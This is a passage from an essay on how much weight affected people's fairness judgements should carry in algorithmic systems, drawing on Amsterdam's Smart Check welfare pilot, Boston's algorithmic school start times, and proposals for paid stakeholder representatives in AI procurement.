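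The Participation Council clearly influenced the model's inputs, but its influence on the decision to stop is much less certain. The city continued for 20 months after receiving the council's advice and ended the project only after the pilot. Groot Wassink gave possible discrimination as his reason, which was one of the council's objections, but this doesn't show that he accepted the others. Officials who wanted another year of testing evidently weren't persuaded that the whole idea was wrong.

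Openresearch.amsterdam calls citizen participation crucial in the development phase and describes the city council's concerns as reflecting those of the Participation Council. These shared concerns don't show that the Participation Council persuaded the city council. In early November 2023, shortly before the decision, De Zwart had also recommended ending the project. His advice and the pilot results came too close together for us to separate their effects. The Participation Council's early opposition may have made politicians more cautious, but there is no direct evidence of this.

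Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes Amsterdam as having followed every piece of advice in the "Responsible AI playbook" and failed anyway. It presents the case as a dispute over whether better methods can make such systems fair or whether some uses of AI are incompatible with human rights. Its description of the city's efforts is somewhat generous, because Amsterdam rejected the main recommendation of the people it planned to screen and never tested for bias against parents. The pilot is strong evidence that passing a bias test in advance doesn't guarantee fair results in use, but it involved one model with a badly chosen cut-off, so it can't show that every welfare algorithm would fail.

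### What the city has done since

Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers screen applications. Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. By then, the city had postponed its promised report on human bias in the welfare process several times.

The Participation Council no longer exists. In December 2023, the executive proposed abolishing it, and the city council decided to do so (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The timing alone doesn't show any connection with Smart Check. A new ordinance provides for an advisory council that can also give unsolicited advice from the perspective of people who use welfare services (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). An amendment that October, the *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), gives these people or representatives of their organizations at least six of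 the council's maximum of twelve seats, but the council still only advises. Fontes and Jansen cite evaluations that found public participation in Amsterdam's AI policy often came late and served mainly to consult people or legitimize plans.

In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city would also reduce fines, stop treating people who make small mistakes as fraudsters, and treat a welfare application as a request for help. These plans address the complaint about suspicion more directly than any change to Smart Check could have.

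The same letter announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by a specific signal, to find out whether bias affects enforcement. Like arrest records, the results of past investigations depend partly on whom officials chose to check. With random checks, the city can estimate each group's real error rate if investigators judge the cases consistently. But it would also be investigating people it has no reason to suspect, so some honest recipients would have to undergo a check to help the city measure how fairly it treats other recipients.

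## How much weight stakeholder judgements should carry

Amsterdam's officials asked welfare recipients for advice, then kept working on Smart Check for 20 months after those recipients had told them to stop. Whether that was wrong depends on how much weight such advice deserves. Researchers who collect people's judgements of fairness generally assume that it deserves some, and their argument goes roughly like this:

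1. Some fairness metrics conflict, and choosing between them is a choice between values.
2. The people a system affects have a claim to a say in that choice, and they know things that its designers don't.
3. Studies can find out what these people think once they have considered the matter properly.
4. Designers should therefore give weight to what the studies find.

The second premise combines two different reasons for giving weight to a parent's judgement. Designers should listen to her if she knows something they don't. They should give her some power if she has a claim to a say, even when she has nothing new to tell them.

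### Boston's school start times

In 2017, Boston's public schools used an algorithm from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to plan new start times. The district wanted teenagers to start later, as sleep research supports, and young children to get home before dark. It also wanted to spend less on buses and distribute the best start times more equally among racial groups. According to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), the plan would have changed 84% of schools' start times. About 54% of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., the slot most families wanted. Under the old schedule, only 39% of white students had that slot, and the share was lower for other groups. The plan would have come close to demographic parity while raising every group's share.

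The district had held 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, but it hadn't made clear to families how their own days would change. Boston Magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won't Change Start Times in 2018* reports that the School Committee approved the plan unanimously on December 6. Parents saw the list of times the next evening. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes one school that would have opened at 7:15 instead of 8:30. Some parents with children at different schools would have had to manage three bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and the superintendent withdrew the plan on December 22 (Associated Press, 2017).

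In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times*, the local branch of the civil rights organization NAACP and two other groups explained what the equal percentages left out. Parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs, so they are less able to rearrange their work around a school day that ends at 1:15, or to pay for childcare afterwards. Suppose 46 of every 100 families in each of two groups get a bad start time, so a metric that counts start times shows no difference. If a quarter of those families can't adapt in one group and half can't in the other, the plan causes serious trouble for about 12 of every 100 families in the first group and 23 in the second.

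The groups also pointed out that more than two thirds of Black and Latino elementary students, and almost 80% of Asian elementary students, would start before 8 or after 9. This doesn't contradict the district's 54%, which covered students of all ages. The district had compared races overall but not within each age group.

In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng and colleagues cite Boston's plan for a new school bus schedule as a case of "fair" technology that failed because stakeholders didn't support it. It is less clear what most families wanted. The MIT professor Joi Ito co-signed a newspaper article against the plan but later had second thoughts. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he describes a photograph in which nearly all the protesting parents were white, in a district where white families made up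 about 15%. Families who stood to gain had less reason to protest. Ito thinks people would have preferred the new schedule overall if they had understood its aims. But civil rights groups still objected, even though they had evidently read the district's equity analysis. According to The Regulatory Review, it is possible that no explanation would have made the plan acceptable.

The district kept the algorithm's new bus routes, which save an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. It dropped the new start times, giving up as much as $15 million in further savings and keeping the unequal schedule. Boston had consulted widely, but families first saw their own children's start times after the vote. If they had seen them earlier, the MIT team could have rerun the algorithm with a limit on how far any school's times could move. That limit would have made the proposed schedule less disruptive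 but probably also less equal.

### Whether metrics are a public question

The first premise is the easiest to defend. Mathematics can show that some metrics conflict, but not whether wrongly jailing one person is worse than wrongly releasing another. In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong (2020) concludes that choosing between metrics has a political dimension that technical work leaves out.

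Steps that look purely technical also involve value judgements. In *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, A. Feder Cooper criticizes a proposal to make predictions fairer by collecting more data only about disadvantaged groups. This may improve the metric, but it means more surveillance of people whom the authorities often already watch closely. Cooper considers this almost certainly unfair for mortgages but perhaps tolerable in health care.

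However, not every question about values should be settled by a survey. If Long's argument that fairness doesn't require equal false positive rates is sound, it remains sound even if 80% of respondents disagree. Where reasonable people differ, democracies already have institutions to decide. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes calls for direct and broad participation in decisions about AI and would leave those decisions to existing political institutions. Participation also takes time and money, so it is hardest for people with little of either.

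One reply is that legislatures have mostly left the choice of fairness metric open, as New York City's law and the EU's AI Act do for hiring software. In practice, a vendor or an official chooses the metric, often without public debate. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight common arguments against democratizing AI as misconceptions, but acknowledge that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. Someone could agree with Himmelreich about direct participation and still want a city council to vote on the metric before officials train the model.

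### Knowledge, entitlement and the relevant community

The idea that people have a right to shape technology at work is much older than fairness metrics. In the 1970s, Scandinavian trade unions and researchers developed participatory design, in which workers help design the tools they will use. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as recognizing workers' democratic right to influence automation. Large American companies adopted similar methods in the 1970s and 1980s, but according to *Power to the People?* (2022), they wanted better products at lower cost, and the process was very unlikely to give participants any power.

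A company that consults workers only to gain information can stop once it has learned enough, and it may decide that sensors or records are a cheaper source. If workers have a right to a say, the company must give them one even when it doesn't need the information.

That right can't belong to only one group when a decision affects several. A bail decision matters to the defendant, to anyone the defendant might harm, and to neighbours who may worry about both crime and wrongful detention. People may also prefer a metric because it helps them. Someone with poor credit, for example, has a reason to favour whichever rule approves more applicants. Self-interest is a good reason not to let one party choose the metric for everyone, though it doesn't normally disqualify people from having a say in politics, since taxpayers vote on taxes.

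*Where Is the Normative Proof?* also raises the problem of who counts as the community. Cooper suggests that the choice of metric should depend more on the community it affects most. In Boston, that community could be the parents who must change their routines, all parents, or everyone who pays for the buses, and each definition might lead to a different choice of metric.

Cooper also recommends that researchers vary their moral assumptions and check whether their conclusions change, as they already do with mathematical assumptions. A study of stakeholders could do this by reporting its results under several definitions of the community. If defendants, victims and neighbours all prefer the same metric, the choice of definition hardly matters. If they don't, a court or agency has to decide whose judgements get more weight, and should explain its decision.

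### Unfair and divided opinions

People's views of fairness can be unjust. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate metric is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the given context. Cooper objects that this treats people as good judges of fairness who broadly agree. The counterexample is affirmative action in the United States, which aims to give people from marginalized groups the opportunities that others already have, but which some white Americans call reverse discrimination. A survey can measure how many people hold that view, but not whether they are right.

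Designers can be as prejudiced as anyone else, so the risk of prejudice is a reason to examine why people hold their judgements, more than a reason to leave the choice to experts. Anti-discrimination law also limits what a majority can choose. An employer can't reject people because of their race, even if most of its staff would call that fair. The law still leaves a choice among many metrics, though, and its limits can change, as the dispute over disparate impact in the United States shows.

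Wong proposes deliberation under a framework called accountability for reasonableness, which Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for decisions about which medical treatments to fund. It requires decision-makers to publish their reasons, to rely on reasons that affected people can accept as relevant, and to hear appeals. Someone must also enforce these conditions. A bank that followed the framework couldn't defend a fairness metric just by reporting that 60% of applicants preferred it. The bank would have to explain the choice to the other 40% in terms they could recognize as fair, even if they still disagreed.

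Averages create another difficulty, because they can hide disagreement, as they did with the loan participants' thresholds, or suggest a preference that nobody holds. With rankings, there may be no majority choice at all. Suppose a bank consults equal numbers of applicants, loan officers and local residents:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity | Predictive parity |
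| Residents | Demographic parity | Predictive parity | Equal opportunity |
| Loan officers | Predictive parity | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |

A bank might ask people to rank three fairness metrics and find that two thirds prefer equal opportunity to demographic parity, two thirds prefer demographic parity to predictive parity, and two thirds prefer predictive parity to equal opportunity. Whichever metric the bank picks, two thirds of people would prefer one specific alternative. If the bank reports only first choices, it will find a three-way tie and may wrongly conclude that people don't mind which metric it uses.

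The bank can at least publish results for each group and recruit enough people from small groups. Giving every group a guaranteed minimum or a veto would make it harder for a majority to sacrifice a minority's interests, but it would also make it harder to change an unfair arrangement that benefits a minority.

The third premise is the weakest. Surveys disagree about which metrics people prefer, and many respondents misunderstand the rules they are judging. In Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues' workshops at Kiva, even employees who think about fairness at work struggled to say how anyone might measure stakeholders' perceptions of it. One pointed out that some lenders had lost money without understanding that this was a risk. Their complaints might show only that Kiva should explain the risk better, not whether it treats lenders fairly.

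Ito suggests deliberative polling, in which a representative sample of residents discusses a policy over several days. This would have reduced both problems in Boston, because the sample would have included families who didn't protest, and participants would have had time to study the trade-offs. The Boston Globe later published a simulation that let readers change the priority given to cost, parents' preferences and students' health. With such a tool, participants could compare outcomes without learning the formulas. But a few days of discussion can't remove conflicts of interest, and the organizers would still choose which priorities participants could adjust.

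### Participation without power

Consultation can also make a decision look legitimate when the participants had no influence on it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They note that some cities require workshops before granting building permits, and that experts may then hold the workshops without taking anyone's recommendations into account.

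"Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images for a training set, or identify photographs to prove that they are human, are doing work, often without pay or meaningful consent. In consultation, designers ask for people's views during a short project but make no lasting commitment to them. Participation as justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides. Most studies of fairness metrics are consultation at best. For example, an online worker who spends half an hour comparing bail algorithms is paid a small fee but has no influence over any court.

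Other researchers have also found that people who take part in AI projects rarely share control over them. Sherry Arnstein's "Ladder of Citizen Participation", a scale from planning theory, ranks participation by how much power citizens gain, as *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) explains. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which Corbett and colleagues applied the ladder to research on participatory AI and found that most of the work informed or consulted people without sharing control with them. *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI labs, found a piecemeal approach that gave participants no power to make decisions and had little lasting effect on the labs.

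Sloane and colleagues suggest that genuinely just machine-learning products appear impossible under capitalism. The examples in their short paper, from urban planning, international development and business, show that participation often fails, but not that it has to. They also recommend paying participants, fitting each consultation to its setting, and keeping a public database of cases where participation failed.

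The organizations in these examples gave people's judgements too little weight, so participation-washing isn't a reason to give them less. An organization could guard against participation-washing by announcing before a study which decisions are still open, including whether to build the system at all. Afterwards, it could publish what it changed in response and why it rejected the other suggestions. This would make it obvious when a workshop had changed nothing, though the organization could still ignore good advice.

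### Evidence, condition or decision

There are at least three views of how much people's judgements should count. Experts could treat them as one kind of evidence. They could be a second condition that a system has to meet alongside a formal audit. Or they could be binding. The three views differ most when people disagree with the audit:

| Role of people's judgements | Passes the audit, but affected people call it unfair | Fails the audit, but affected people call it fair |
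|---|---|---|
| Evidence for experts | Experts decide | Experts decide |
| Second condition | Not fair | Not fair |
| Binding decision | Organization can't use it | Organization can use it if the law allows |

Experts who treat stakeholder judgements as evidence can discount a complaint that rests on a misunderstanding and give weight to a good point that only one person makes. For example, one participant in a loan study made a point about age and credit history that would have been lost in a vote. But experts can also ignore judgements they find inconvenient. Treating judgements as evidence makes use of what stakeholders know, but it does little to meet their claim to a say in what counts as fair.

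Lindermayr and colleagues propose the second condition, arguing that a fair system must be formally verifiable at every stage and that the people subject to its decisions must also judge it fair. Either requirement alone would miss some problems. Patients couldn't have noticed the racial disparity in the hospital software, and Boston's percentages didn't show which parents would be unable to collect their children at 1:15.

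The proposal doesn't specify how many people have to approve. If a majority is enough, a system can pass even when nearly everyone in a small group rejects it. If most members of every group have to approve, each group has a veto. The result also depends on whom the researchers ask and when, since applicants who were refused a loan may rate any model as unfair.

An organization could also try to pass an audit by improving its publicity instead of its system. Lindermayr and colleagues partly anticipate this, since they want people's judgements to be informed and well calibrated. An auditor would therefore have to check what participants understood as well as what they approved of.

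Their two conditions define a fair system but don't determine when to use one. Boston's old start times and the decisions of Amsterdam's caseworkers might have failed both conditions too. If officials test only the new system, they will tend to keep the old one, however unfair it is. They should compare the new system with whatever the organization will do instead.

Making people's judgements binding takes their claim to a say most seriously, and it is most plausible for questions about a system's purpose. Parents don't need to know what a false discovery rate is to decide whether they want an agency to score families. Binding judgements are harder to justify for the choice of metric, where opinions are often unstable and participants may not see the consequences for other people. People also have a stronger claim to more than consultation when they can't avoid the system. A borrower can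 sometimes go to another bank, but a welfare applicant has only one welfare office.

### What organizations have done with people's views

Any of these views requires an organization that is prepared to act on what it hears, and in the late 2010s many technology companies were not. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies and surveyed 267 practitioners. Only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot of priority or more, and 36% said it gave none. Among the roughly one quarter of respondents who were asked about fairness metrics, 23% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had them.

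Teams ran user studies, but 51% of respondents said it was at least very accurate that they often found serious problems only after release. A researcher on a chatbot team said they could recruit only eight or ten people at a time. One engineer expected to learn of a problem when "someone raises hell online". Teams also had trouble deciding which groups to compare. For software that grades essays, one director thought the important division might be between native and non-native speakers rather than between the usual demographic groups. People who use a product could supply this kind of knowledge before its release.

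These figures are seven years old and predate most laws on AI, so they can't describe companies today. They may have been too favourable even at the time, because the researchers looked for interviewees on teams whose products had already received bad publicity, and many of them were unusually committed to fairness.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 AI projects, mostly public, civic or humanitarian, in which stakeholders had some documented way to influence decisions. Many involved stakeholders at more than one stage.

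| Stage | Projects with participation |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

The top row is encouraging, because people who help define the problem can question the purpose of a system and the outcome it predicts. It seems to conflict with a 2023 study by Delgado and colleagues, which found, according to Elmqvist and colleagues' summary, that most participation came after the main design decisions. The difference may arise because Mushkani left out projects that only tested a product on users, which usually happens late. The catalogue also doesn't include every project, and half of its records come from North America and Europe, where projects are easier to find online.

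Mushkani classified only three of the 131 projects as co-governance, though 39 were community-led. Projects qualified for the catalogue if people could influence decisions, so the table doesn't show how often they did. The low numbers for training and development are a particular concern for fairness metrics, because developers can build a metric into training, as Rahman and colleagues did, and people who see only the finished model can't change the weights.

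### Representatives with a standing role

Most of these studies end when the researchers publish. *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program* (Lenhart, June 2026) proposes that US agencies give affected people a lasting role, modelled on drug regulation. During the AIDS epidemic, patients demanded a say in how researchers designed drug trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to involve them in 1988 and put the first patient representative on an advisory committee in 1993. It now has more than 200 representatives. It trains them, hires them as temporary government employees, and covers their travel costs and lost pay.

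Patient representatives advise on which outcomes a trial should measure and how much risk is acceptable in return for a benefit. Lenhart sees these decisions as closely parallel to choosing a metric and deciding which error rates are acceptable. Under Lenhart's proposal, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, would consult representatives before buying an AI system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would involve them in drafting standards for particular uses, such as hiring. Lenhart also wants Congress to write a similar role into new AI laws.

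The plan answers several of the objections. Representatives would be paid, have time to learn how the metrics work, and be able to influence a purchase before the agency committed to it. But they would only advise, and a few people can't reflect all the disagreement within a group. Lenhart replies that patient representatives often belong to communities of people with the same condition and can pass on their experiences. This is reasonable, but people with such connections are probably more organized and confident than most, and training will make them even less typical.

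Drug regulation also differs from hiring or lending because patients with the same disease mostly want a drug that works, and one patient's recovery rarely comes at another's expense. Job applicants, by contrast, compete for the same position. Two equally well-trained representatives could still recommend different metrics because they speak for people with opposing interests, so an agency would need several representatives and a rule for handling their disagreements.

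Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, suggest questions that such representatives could ask. They want every important audit to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. They also want affected communities to influence a system's objectives before its release. The EU's AI Act, they note, currently only encourages including affected groups in assessments of fundamental rights "where appropriate". Their test would fit into existing assessments without a new regulator, but an auditor who finds that a vendor alone chose the objective would still need the authority to act on that finding.

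Even the FDA's patient representatives have complained that they don't know what effect they have on decisions. The agency has set up a central staff to support them and tried to explain their influence better. Lenhart recommends that any pilot for AI measure the representatives' effect on final decisions from the start. To do that, an agency would have to record its preferred metric before consulting them, so that anyone could later see whether its choice had changed.
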